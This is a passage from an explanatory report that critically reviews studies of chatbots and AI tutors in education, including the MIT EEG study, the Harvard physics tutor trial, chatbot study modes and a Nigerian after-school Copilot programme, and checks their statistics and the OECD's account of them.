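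Students who had the teacher mostly took the steps in order, while those who had ChatGPT took them out of order more often and tended to skip evaluation, going straight from an answer to the next question or back to the essay. The ChatGPT group also asked more practical questions, aimed at getting the next piece of work done.

The missing evaluation step matters because chatbots make mistakes, and because checking advice against their own drafts should produce much of students' learning. But Chen and colleagues suggest that social pressure may explain part of the difference. A teacher who has just explained something expects a response, so the student has to think of one. If so, the teacher prompted extra evaluation, and the chatbot may not have suppressed any. Asking ChatGPT again also takes almost no effort, so trial and error is reasonable when students can easily judge an answer by trying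 it out, but it works badly when they can't tell a good paragraph from a bad one.

### Brain activity and forgotten sentences

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) measured students' brain activity as they wrote. The MIT Media Lab team released the study in June 2025, before peer review. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the researchers recruited 60 people aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston, and 54 completed three writing sessions. In each session, they had 20 minutes to write a short essay on a question from an American college entrance test, such as whether we should always think before we speak.

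Eighteen people wrote with ChatGPT, 18 could search Google without AI answers, and 18, the researchers' "brain-only" group, had no tools. Everyone stayed in the same group for the first three sessions, which took place over several months. Eighteen of the 54 returned for a fourth session. Half of them had used ChatGPT and now wrote without it, and the other half had written without tools and now used ChatGPT.

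Each participant wore an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, whose electrodes pick up the voltages that brain activity produces at the scalp. The researchers measured how strongly the signals at different electrodes depended on one another (connectivity) at several frequencies. Connectivity was strongest and most widespread in the brain-only group, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays.

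After writing, participants had to quote a sentence from their essay. The OECD's overview reports that 12% of the ChatGPT group could do so, compared with 89% of the other two groups. The 89% figure is correct (16 out of 18 people), but the 12% figure can't be right, because no whole number of people out of 18 comes to 12%. In the paper, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly in the first session, so three (17%) succeeded. The mistake barely changes the size of the gap, but the OECD does not mention that the figures come from the first session. The gap narrowed in later sessions, when participants could expect the question.

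The result shows that many ChatGPT users had not taken in the wording of their own essays, which fits the generation effect, the tendency to remember material better when you produce it yourself. It does not show whether they had taken in the ideas. The search group quoted their essays as accurately as the group with no tool, so using outside help did not in itself harm recall. The difference seems to have come from composing the sentences.

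In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users showed greater brain connectivity than before but did not reach the level of people who had worked without tools from the start. The researchers call this under-engagement and use the term "cognitive debt" for the later harm that builds up when people let a tool do the work. People who switched from no tools to ChatGPT remembered more and showed increased activity in several brain areas. The OECD concludes from this session that "initial cognitive activation is crucial" before students use generative AI.

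That is a very strong conclusion to draw from nine people in each direction. The brain-only group had already written three essays unaided, while the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, so the difference may reflect practice. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that participants were also returning to a topic they had already written about, which may draw on different mental resources than writing about a new one. A fairer test would have kept some people in their original groups for the fourth essay. Teachers may still have good reasons to ask for a first draft before students open a chatbot, but this session provides little evidence for doing so.

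### Criticism of the MIT study and the researchers' replies

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed criticism in *Comment on Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They praise the researchers for collecting a valuable dataset but question the sample, the statistics and several conclusions.

They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the more usual 80% chance, it needed roughly 100, still almost twice as many as took part. Small samples matter most for the fourth session and for comparisons between essay topics, some of which involved only two to four essays per group. They matter much less for the quotation test in the first session, where chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 3 people and 16.

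The EEG analysis has a more serious problem. The researchers compared many electrode pairs and ran up to 1,000 separate statistical analyses. At the usual threshold, about 50 of 1,000 tests would be significant even if the groups did not differ. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for this where they made multiple comparisons, but according to Stanković and colleagues, the paper does not clearly explain how they did so or how they chose which analyses to run.

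The ranking of the three groups is also less consistent than the abstract suggests. At some frequencies, the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search group. In the beta band, the critics count more significant connections for ChatGPT users than for the brain-only group. The study calls a connection "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with few significant connections does not necessarily have weak brain activity overall.

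Stanković and colleagues also found contradictions in the report of the fourth session. In one place, former ChatGPT users quote more accurately than people who had just started using it, but in the discussion they quote less accurately. The OECD repeats the second version, that people who began with ChatGPT and then worked alone had poor recall, without mentioning the conflict. The critics add that reciting a sentence is a poor test of understanding. The researchers also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been more informative, but did not report the results.

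Even a perfect EEG analysis couldn't show whether weaker connectivity reflected less thought, lower motivation, a different strategy or more efficient work. Kosmyna accepts much of this. She told Scientific American that greater connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, since it can be a sign of deep engagement but also of inefficient thinking or overload. People may put less effort into a task because they have mastered it, as an experienced driver does when changing gear, or because they have handed it over, and EEG alone can't tell the two apart.

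Press coverage went further than the study. Time reported that ChatGPT users "got lazier with each subsequent essay", often copying and pasting by the end, though it also mentioned the small sample and the lack of peer review. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* described a "wave of panic". Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, asked journalists not to use words such as "stupid", "brain rot", "harm" or "damage", and pointed to the limitations they had listed. Kosmyna also told Scientific American that the study could not show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think.

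The researchers were right about the headlines, but their own wording encouraged some of them. "Cognitive debt" implies a lasting cost, and they wrote in the abstract that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". Lower EEG connectivity is not underperformance if higher connectivity is neither good nor bad. The 2025 FAQ does not address the statistical criticisms that followed. *PAUSE* (September 2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, still described the MIT study as a preprint.

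### Taking the chatbot away

Liu and colleagues tested whether chatbots make people less willing to think by taking the chatbot away and seeing whether people still tried. They ran three randomised controlled trials with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Participants in the AI groups practised with GPT-5, which already had the correct answers, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem with no penalty and no effect on their pay, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of persistence.

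| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with GPT-5 could meet that threshold by copying. The analysis therefore kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the control group, which lost many of its weakest people. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on an easy fractions test that everyone took beforehand. The effect size for unaided performance fell from 0.45 to 0.20, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

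The evidence that AI help lowers unaided performance is stronger than the evidence that it reduces persistence, although the reading trial found both effects in a smaller sample. In all three trials, the control group spent the practice period solving problems alone, which is what the final test required. The AI users' lack of practice could explain much of the gap between the groups, even if AI help didn't change people's willingness to work.

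How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Working alone later, they solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People who asked for answers also skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints.

But the people in these groups chose whether and how to use the chatbot. Those who ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group, although neither group had any AI help. The most likely explanation is that they were better at fractions or more determined to begin with, in ways that three easy questions at the start did not reveal. The same kind of difference may also separate people who asked for hints from people who asked for answers. Liu and colleagues caution that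 this part of their analysis may not show cause and effect.

They offer two explanations for giving up sooner. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort feels excessive. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out what they can do. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed at losing a useful tool halfway through a task. In the second trial, the control group also lost a sidebar, but it contained only solutions they had already seen. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final problems followed immediately, so the trials do not show whether people were still giving up more easily the next day.

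A smaller study, *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026), compared high school students' behaviour while they used AI as a tutor, as a collaborator and as a "solver" that supplied answers. Students did the most independent processing with the tutor and the least with the solver, and they began less of the work on their own before turning to the solver than before turning to the tutor. Observers also judged that students showed more signs of stress with the tutor, which may help explain why students with a free choice so often ask for the answer. The students' behaviour changed with the AI's role, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that laziness is a fixed trait.

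A lasting habit would show only in data covering months or years. *PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they did worse on later supervised questions about what they had retained. This may well be the same research as the working paper by Rismanchian and colleagues, which closely matches the description and found falling scores on supervised word problems. The result is more relevant to schools than a 15-minute session with fractions, because the students were doing real coursework over a long period. But other changes over the same years, such as the pandemic's disruption of schooling, may explain part of the decline.

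## An AI tutor in a university physics course

The most striking evidence for the second half of the OECD's claim, that educational tools can improve learning, comes from Harvard University. In autumn 2023, the same term as the Turkish trial, a team led by physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller compared a GPT-4 tutor with a class in an introductory physics course. Students learned more from the tutor, usually in less time. The study appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 as *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*.

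### How the trial worked

The study's 194 participants were taking a physics course for life science students, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). The researchers split them into two groups for two lessons, a week apart. In the first week, one group went to class while the other learned the same material at home with the tutor. In the second week, the groups swapped.

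This is a crossover design, in which every student tries both methods. If one group had stronger students, they would raise the tutor's results in one week and the class's results in the other. An easy topic could not favour either method, because one group learned it from the tutor and the other learned it in class.

The class was a high standard to compare the AI tutor against. Miller told the Harvard Gazette that the course was already "very, very well taught". Kestin teaches by "active learning", in which students first work on problems with classmates while the lecturer gives feedback. Explanations come after some trial and error, according to the American public broadcaster KQED.

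Students took a short test before and after each lesson. They averaged 4.4 after using the tutor and 3.6 after the class. The researchers reported that the tutor about doubled the learning gain, which implies a starting average of around 2.8 and gains of about 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 with the class. The same result can be described as a final score 22% higher, which sounds much less impressive.

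The OECD's overview gives an effect size of 0.63 and a sample of 316. The sample counts test results rather than students, with 142 from tutor lessons and 174 from classes. If all 194 students had completed both lessons, there would have been 194 results of each kind, so more than a quarter of the possible tutor results are missing, compared with about a tenth of the class results. If the students who skipped the home lesson were the less motivated ones, the comparison overstates the tutor's benefit, though the researchers adjusted for earlier physics scores.

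The figure of 0.63 is also correct, but it is the lowest of the paper's estimates. Many students scored near the top of the test after using the tutor, so the test could not measure everything they had learned. An analysis that allows for this gives a range of 0.73 to 1.3. The OECD quotes that range in its chapter on AI tutors but does not explain why it differs from the figure in the overview. Even at 0.63, the average student after a tutor lesson did better than about 74% of students after a class.

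The class lasted 60 minutes. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, and about 30% spent more than 60. Students also felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor, but did not enjoy the lesson noticeably more.

### How the tutor taught

Students at home worked on the same activities as those in class. KQED reports that Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in the lesson and instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The tutor was also supposed to reveal only one step at a time.

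The team wrote the solutions into the instructions, so GPT-4 did not have to work out the physics. This was a sensible precaution, because the same model often failed on the Turkish maths problems. Kestin began building the tutor's website the summer before the trial. He found it easy to adapt to other courses, and a Harvard mathematics instructor planned to use a version the following year.

### Intelligent tutoring systems

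Personalised learning means adjusting the pace, tasks or explanations to each student. Programmers have tried for decades to automate it with intelligent tutoring systems. These typically contain a model of the subject, an estimate of what the student already knows, and a rule for choosing the next problem. The model includes the skills the subject requires and the mistakes students tend to make. The rule might be to move on when the estimated probability that the student has mastered a skill reaches 95%.

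A common way to make the estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s. Suppose a system puts the chance that Maya, an invented student, can compare the areas of two circles at 40%. It assumes that students with the skill still slip up 10% of the time, and that students without it guess correctly 20% of the time. If Maya gets a question right, the new estimate is:

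chance that she has the skill = (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%

If she gets it wrong, the estimate falls to about 8%. The full method then raises either figure slightly, because she may have learned something from the attempt.

Such systems can work well, but they take a lot of labour to build. In the OECD's chapter on AI tutors, Yuheng Li and Xiangen Hu explain that experts had to write the rules, questions, expected answers and feedback for every subject. Older conversational systems, such as AutoTutor, could stall when a student typed something the designers had not expected.

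A language model can interpret almost any answer and compose a relevant reply, which removes much of that problem. But a developer still has to decide what students should learn, how to track their progress and when to withhold help.

Hu helped develop the Socratic Playground, a prototype that combines the two approaches. It uses GPT-4 to hold the conversation but keeps one list of points a good answer should include and another of common misconceptions. The system compares each student reply with both lists, then uses structured instructions to prompt GPT-4 for a particular kind of response, such as a "why" question, a request to clarify or a hint. Its designers have mainly tried it with short argumentative essays, but the method is easier to see in a physics problem.

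Suppose Maya's teacher enters the question "Water flows through a pipe that narrows to half its diameter. What happens to its speed?" A full answer needs three points: the same volume of water must pass through every part of the pipe each second, half the diameter means a quarter of the area, and so the water flows four times as fast. The list of misconceptions includes "half the diameter means half the area".

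Maya answers that the speed doubles, because the pipe is half as wide. An ordinary chatbot would probably correct her and show the calculation. The Socratic Playground would match her answer to the misconception and might ask her to work out the areas of two circles, 2 cm and 1 cm across. She gets about 3.1 and 0.8 square centimetres, and notices that the second is a quarter of the first. When asked what this means for the water, she says it has to go four times as fast or it would pile up behind the narrow part.

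She has now made all three points, but with a lot of prompting. The tutor should therefore ask her next, without hints, how much faster the flow would be if the pipe narrowed to a third of its diameter. If she says nine times, she has probably understood, but if she says three, she relied on the prompts more than her last answer suggested.

There is little evidence yet on whether the Socratic Playground improves learning. About 20 adults tried it in a Hong Kong pilot, and most agreed that its questions helped them think more critically. The pilot had no comparison group. Some participants waited five to ten seconds for a reply. In one session, GPT-4 invented a German energy law. The user happened to question it, but a student who knew less about Germany could have put it in an essay.

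The Harvard tutor was simpler than this in that all students worked on the same activities, although it adapted its replies and let them go at their own pace. The trial is therefore evidence for individual feedback and pacing, but little evidence for or against software that chooses a different path for each student.

### Objections to the Harvard result

Harvard students are unusually good at learning, and probably at learning alone. They had a reason to follow a 49-minute lesson at home, and most could do so without a teacher present. Many 15-year-olds would need more supervision and might not read well enough to learn physics from a typed conversation.

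The instructors' preparation also makes the tutor hard to copy. A school could not expect the same result from a chatbot given only a one-line instruction to act as a physics tutor. Written solutions are less necessary with newer models, but Kestin's feedback notes came from teaching the course, and a model that can solve a problem cannot necessarily predict where students will get stuck.

A more basic difficulty is that the two groups differed in more than the AI tutor. Students with the tutor worked at home, individually and at their own pace, while the others had classmates, a lecturer and a fixed timetable. Students who worked through Kestin's questions and solutions on a website, with no chatbot, might have gained some of the same advantage. Gašević and Yan warn in the OECD's book against crediting a technology with gains that may come from the teaching method it delivers. Kestin and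 colleagues tried to avoid this by using the same teaching principles in both lessons, but they could not make the conditions identical.

The trial also covered only two lessons, with tests soon after each. The novelty of AI chatbots may have helped, since ChatGPT was then less than a year old. A few questions on each topic in the final exam would have shown whether the advantage lasted. Without them, the study can't support the OECD's statement that educational tools tend to bring "sustained" improvements.

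The result is still important because the gain was in learning and not just task performance. Kestin told the Harvard Gazette that AI tutors should help students prepare for in-person teaching, not replace it. The researchers suggest using the tutor to introduce a topic and saving class time for advanced problems and group work, which their tests did not measure.

Other educational tools have done less well. According to the OECD's chapter on AI tutors, some trials of Khanmigo found no significant difference in short-term test scores between students who used it and those who searched the web. However, students said they felt safer asking it "stupid" questions than asking a teacher.

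### Why the Turkish tutor produced no gain

GPT Tutor, the more restrictive chatbot in the Turkish trial, left exam scores almost unchanged. It and the Harvard tutor ran on the same model in the same term, and both had solutions written by teachers and instructions to make students think first, so those features alone can't explain their different results.

| | Harvard tutor | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
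| Students | University students | High school students in grades 9 to 11 |
| Purpose | Learning a new topic | Practising a topic after the teacher had reviewed it |
| Typical time with the tutor | 49 minutes per lesson | About 17 minutes per session |
| Comparison group | Active-learning class | Practice with notes and a textbook |
| Full solutions | Available in steps, after an attempt | Never |
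| Effect size on the later test | 0.63 | −0.01 |

The most important difference is probably the tutors' purpose. Harvard students relied on the tutor to introduce the material, so a good explanation could help them a lot. The Turkish students had already had the material explained to them, so GPT Tutor could add only what they might gain from a short period of practice, and students with a textbook practiced too.

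A more recent experiment fits this explanation. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without an ordinary generative AI tool that had no special teaching instructions. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and the gain was still there a week later. The quality of their essays changed little. This is almost the reverse of the pattern the OECD warned about. An ordinary chatbot may be useful for explaining new material but bad for practice exercises.

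The tutors' different rules about revealing solutions may also matter. A student who stayed stuck with GPT Tutor might finish the session without seeing how to solve the problem, while the Harvard tutor could reveal the answer once the student had tried. Refusing to give answers prevents copying, but at some point a worked example teaches more than another hint. No one has tested these differences one at a time, so this explanation is a guess.

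GPT Tutor boosted students' practice scores more than twice as much as GPT Base did, but Li and Hu mistakenly write in the OECD's chapter on AI tutors that it did not give students the artificial boost that GPT Base did. The error implies that practice scores will reflect learning if a tutor withholds answers. Teachers who saw only the practice scores would have overestimated learning most with GPT Tutor, the better-designed chatbot.

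### Study modes in ordinary chatbots

Since 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have put tutoring features inside their general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), it asks guiding questions, offers hints, breaks topics into sections and sets quizzes. It judges a student's level from their answers and, if memory is on, from earlier chats. Study mode follows standing instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and education specialists, and the company warned that the mode might behave inconsistently.

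Google followed in August with Guided Learning in Gemini. It also uses standing instructions, along with LearnLM, a family of models fine-tuned for teaching, according to Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*. Google said in its launch announcement, *Guided Learning in Gemini*, that it had found better instructions alone were not enough. Anthropic's Learning Mode for Claude also guides students towards an answer without doing the work for them, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*.

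Unlike the Harvard tutor or GPT Tutor, these modes can handle almost any subject, but no teacher has written solutions or feedback for the problem a student brings.

These modes are also optional. OpenAI advertises that users can turn study mode on and off during a conversation, and Maginative's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* notes that Gemini users can easily go back to direct answers. Claude users choose whether to use Learning Mode. Even in ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, students select study mode from a menu, according to *ChatGPT Edu Study Mode Now Available*, a guide from California State University, Northridge.

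Students who tire of hints can turn study mode off and get the answer with a click or two, which could undo much of the benefit. Many GPT Tutor students changed their approach only when asking for the answer kept failing. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own team accepts that the standard chatbot can serve as an "answer machine". The off switch is reasonable for adults who need a quick fact and should not have to sit through a lesson. But for homework, the students most tempted to skip the thinking are also the least likely to leave study mode on.

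### What the first trials found

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (March 2026) reports early results from a randomised trial of study mode with more than 300 college students. The students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics in sessions of about 40 minutes. Two groups used different versions of study mode, while a control group used resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had shortened some students' study time.

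OpenAI counted everyone offered study mode, including those who barely used it, so the trial gives a realistic estimate of what happens when a university makes the tool available. But no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the special instructions helped. This is a serious gap, given Contractor and Reyes's result with ordinary AI.

OpenAI concluded that exam scores miss too much, and announced its own measures for tracking persistence, motivation and other outcomes over time. *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a post on a Durham University site, questioned the motives of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. The suspicion is fair, especially after a mixed result. Tracking students for longer is still a good idea, provided that independent researchers control the tests.

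Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a larger and longer experiment, with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on a shared device. Teachers planned each lesson, wrote the opening questions and led a class discussion afterwards. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests.

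Students in the Guided Learning classrooms finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. That conversion uses typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, where students often learn little in a school year, so it would be misleading to apply it to a country like Germany.

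Students who were already good at maths benefited most. By the researchers' estimate, a student who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who began one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Google acknowledges this and suspects that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills held weaker students back. If so, a tutor that works through typed conversation may widen the gaps that personalised learning is supposed to close.

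Only 5% of conversations focused on getting direct answers, far less than in the Turkish trial. Supervision probably explains much of the difference, since these students worked in class with a partner on a task the teacher had planned. Google's study, like OpenAI's, had no group using the company's ordinary chatbot. The result is good evidence for teacher-led lessons with Guided Learning, but only weak evidence about a student using it alone at home.

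Google has also tested LearnLM with 165 British secondary students on Eedi, an online maths platform. Human tutors checked the model's messages before students saw them. Google reports that only 0.1% of messages contained factual errors, and that students tutored this way were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve problems on the next topic than those with human tutors alone. The trial doesn't show how well a study mode works, because no human checks a study mode's messages.

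Study modes blur the OECD's line between general-purpose chatbots and educational tools. By the OECD's definition, ChatGPT is an educational tool in study mode, because OpenAI has instructed it to support learning, and a general-purpose chatbot when the mode is off. A student can switch between the two several times in one piece of homework. Researchers therefore can't learn which kind of tool students used from a survey that asks whether they use ChatGPT. Schools can't solve the problem by approving or banning a product by name, because they would need to know which mode students use and what they do when the hints become annoying.

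## A Nigerian after-school programme and other guided uses of ordinary chatbots

Students can switch off a chatbot's study mode, but this is less of a problem when a teacher is walking around the room. The OECD argues that even an ordinary chatbot can help students learn if a teacher gives it a clear purpose. Its strongest evidence is a randomised controlled trial in Nigeria. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues reported in a World Bank working paper, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), that students who used Microsoft Copilot in an after-school programme did better in English by the end than students who had no such programme.

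### Six weeks with Copilot in Benin City

The programme ran in June and July 2024 at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, all with computer labs. First-year senior secondary students, who are typically 15, could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, two a week. They worked in pairs at a shared computer, with about 30 students in the room. Copilot was free and ran on GPT-4, the same model as both chatbots in the Turkish trial.

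The teachers had taken three days of training, and in the first session they warned students about Copilot's errors and biases and about relying on it too much. Each later session covered one topic from the English curriculum, matched to what students were studying in class. The teacher gave the pairs an opening prompt for Copilot, and they could then ask it whatever they liked. The teacher walked around to keep them on the topic and offered follow-up questions to pairs who needed them, but did not teach the topic. At the end, the students discussed what they had learned and what they had found difficult.

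The prompts told Copilot to act as a tutor instead of simply supplying answers. They drew on research into learning, including the Bjorks' work on desirable difficulties, and used names and customs from southern Nigeria. For a lesson on conditional sentences, a similar prompt might tell Copilot to explain the rule with a story about a local market, ask the pair for two sentences of their own, and wait for an answer before correcting them. *From chalkboards to chatbots*, a World Bank blog post about the programme, quotes a student who said AI can be anything you want, "depending on the prompt you write".

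Power cuts and lost internet connections were common during the sessions, and many students struggled to create accounts in the first weeks. On average, students with a place in the programme attended 72% of the sessions.

### What the students gained

About half of the eligible students volunteered. The researchers drew lots to give 657 of them a place and assign the other 671 to a control group that continued with ordinary classes. Afterwards, both groups took a multiple-choice test on paper, so the trial measured learning and not just task performance. The ranges in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

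| Outcome | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.46 |
| Digital skills | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.29 |
| All three combined | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.44 |
| School's own end-of-term English exam | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.34 |

The paper's headline result, a combined effect of 0.31, is partly based on questions about AI, which the programme taught and the control group's ordinary lessons presumably did not. The English effect of 0.24 is a fairer measure, and would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The school exam is the most convincing result because the schools ran it independently and it covered more than the programme had. But students took it on 12 July, a day after the last session, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasted.

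De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That figure mostly reflects how little students in Nigeria typically learn in a school year, as was also the case in Google's trial in Sierra Leone.

Stronger students gained more. On the combined test, a student who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.46, compared with 0.16 for one who began the same distance below. The estimated gain was also much larger for girls than for boys, who gained almost nothing. The researchers advise caution about that difference because a girls' school with low earlier results seems to have influenced it.

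One school, Idia College, also had a large effect on the overall result. It supplied almost three in ten of the students who took the test. Without it, the combined effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16, with a margin of error that just includes zero. The researchers say this is understandable because a smaller sample has less statistical power. That widens the margin of error, but it doesn't explain why the estimate halved. The programme probably worked much better at Idia College than at most of the other schools.

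The trial also lost many students. The final test was taken by 64% of those with a place and 50% of the control group. Some test-takers had no earlier exam score, so the main estimates use data from 654 students, fewer than half of those in the lottery. If different kinds of students dropped out of each group, the two groups were no longer comparable.

To check for this, the researchers calculated how much the result would change if the programme's extra test-takers had all been its highest scorers, or all its lowest. They report that the English effect stays between 0.20 and 0.24. That range looks too narrow. Matching the two groups' drop-out rates would mean removing about 22% of the programme's test-takers. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top 22% lowers a group's average by almost 0.4 standard deviations, which is more than enough to erase the gain. Assuming that the extra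 test-takers were all top scorers is extreme, and another of the researchers' corrections, which gives extra weight to students who resembled the dropouts, still puts the English effect at 0.19. The gain is probably real, but it is less certain than the researchers suggest.

In December 2025, a World Bank analytics team confirmed that the code reproduces the published results, according to De Simone and colleagues' *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025). That makes a computing error unlikely but doesn't resolve the problem of students dropping out of the study. The package includes the data, so outside researchers can examine that problem themselves.

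### Chatbot, teacher or extra study time?

The control group had no after-school programme. A student with average attendance spent about 13 extra hours on English, with a partner, a supervising teacher, carefully written prompts and Copilot, and the trial measures the effect of all of these together. The OECD's overview says only that the control group "did not have access to it", meaning Copilot, so a reader could easily assume that both groups attended an after-school programme and only one used the chatbot.

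De Simone and colleagues accept that they tested Copilot, the prompts and the teachers' guidance as a package, and attribute the gains to the combination. They don't think extra time with a teacher explains the result, because human tutoring tends to have very little effect unless it is one-to-one or in small groups. They also cite a comparison of older tutoring software in El Salvador and China, which suggests that extra lesson time is unlikely to be the main cause of gains in countries like Nigeria.

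They compare these results with a review of education trials in low- and middle-income countries, which found a median effect of 0.10 on test scores overall and 0.14 on reading. The Nigerian programme ranks above about 80% of those trials overall, and near the 70th percentile for language. In India, an after-school programme using adaptive software raised Hindi scores by 0.23, about the same as the Nigerian gain in English, but took four and a half months.

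These comparisons make the programme look effective but don't show which part of it worked. Each teacher had a roomful of students, so the point about group size is a reasonable argument that the teachers' attention wasn't the main cause. It is a weaker argument against study time, because students spent those hours on curriculum topics that the test covered and would probably have learned something from a textbook and exercises.

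Students in Google's Sierra Leone trial gained about as much without any extra class time. This makes it a little less likely that extra time explains all of the Nigerian gain, though the trial covered a different subject, country and product.

De Simone and colleagues call for trials with additional groups, including one with human tutors and no technology. The most useful addition would be a group that attended the same sessions, with the same teachers and topics, but worked from textbooks. Comparing that group's results with the Copilot group's would give a direct estimate of what the chatbot added.

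### Limiting what the chatbot supplies

Copilot had no built-in restriction against giving full answers in the Nigerian programme, whereas the British story-writing experiment strictly limited what the AI could provide. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked people to write eight-sentence stories online. One group had no help, another could request a single three-sentence idea from a language model, and a third could request up to five. Everyone then wrote the story without AI.

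The two groups with access to AI ideas wrote stories that readers rated more highly, and the less creative writers benefited most. Doshi and Hauser collected 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories from 600 readers. They excluded stories by people in the no-help group who admitted to using AI, which shows that a ban is hard to enforce when people work unsupervised.

The stories written with AI ideas also resembled one another more, which a teacher marking thirty of them would notice. Each writer gets a better rating, so has little reason to worry about this. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* quotes the researchers' concern that those ratings will encourage people to use AI more, which would make stories even more alike. A teacher could ask students to write down an idea of their own before they see the chatbot's, but the experiment did not test whether that preserves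 variety.

The chatbot had a larger role in the OECD's Indonesian example. Darmawansah and colleagues (2025) compared students who used ChatGPT with students who used a search engine to prepare argumentative speeches in English, a foreign language for them. The ChatGPT group first learned how to write prompts and used the chatbot to gather information. Students within each group then followed a script for working together. Finally, they mapped out their arguments, with the ChatGPT group using the chatbot again, and gave their speeches.

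The ChatGPT group improved more in argumentation. Its members supported their claims with more facts and used ChatGPT's counterarguments. They also rated their own critical thinking and teamwork more highly, but this is weak evidence, because the Turkish students judged their own learning so badly. The results depended on how well students wrote prompts and how good their English already was.

The OECD calls the improvement a learning gain but does not say whether students had to argue about a new topic without ChatGPT. If they were marked only on the speeches they had prepared with it, the study measured something closer to task performance, because a student can deliver a good rebuttal that a chatbot suggested and still be unable to think of one in the next debate.

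### Checking what students can do alone

A university programming course took almost the opposite approach, letting students use ChatGPT freely but changing how it assessed them. In *Computer Science Education in ChatGPT Era*, Kosar, Ostojić and colleagues (2024) divided 182 first-year students into two groups, only one of which used ChatGPT for practical assignments.

According to the OECD's overview, the teachers redesigned the course in three ways. They rewrote the home assignments so that a chatbot could not complete them directly. They used lab time for oral defences, in which students had to answer questions about the code they had submitted. A student who pasted in code from ChatGPT would still have to explain, for example, why one class inherits from another and what would break if it didn't. The teachers also replaced the mid-term with a pencil-and-paper exam on concepts.

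The groups did about equally well on the assignments, the mid-terms and the course as a whole. Kosar and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is safe for beginners if teachers adopt "specific measures and adjustments". Unlike GPT Base in the Turkish trial, ChatGPT did not raise marks even on work students could use it for. The assignments may therefore have given teachers a more accurate picture of what students knew.

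Equal results do not prove that ChatGPT had no effect. The p-value for the mid-terms was 0.856, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 86% of the time. If the groups were equal in size, the difference was about 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 in either direction. A loss as large as the one in Turkey (0.19) falls within that margin. The study also found no benefit from ChatGPT, and students in the other group could have used it at home without telling anyone.

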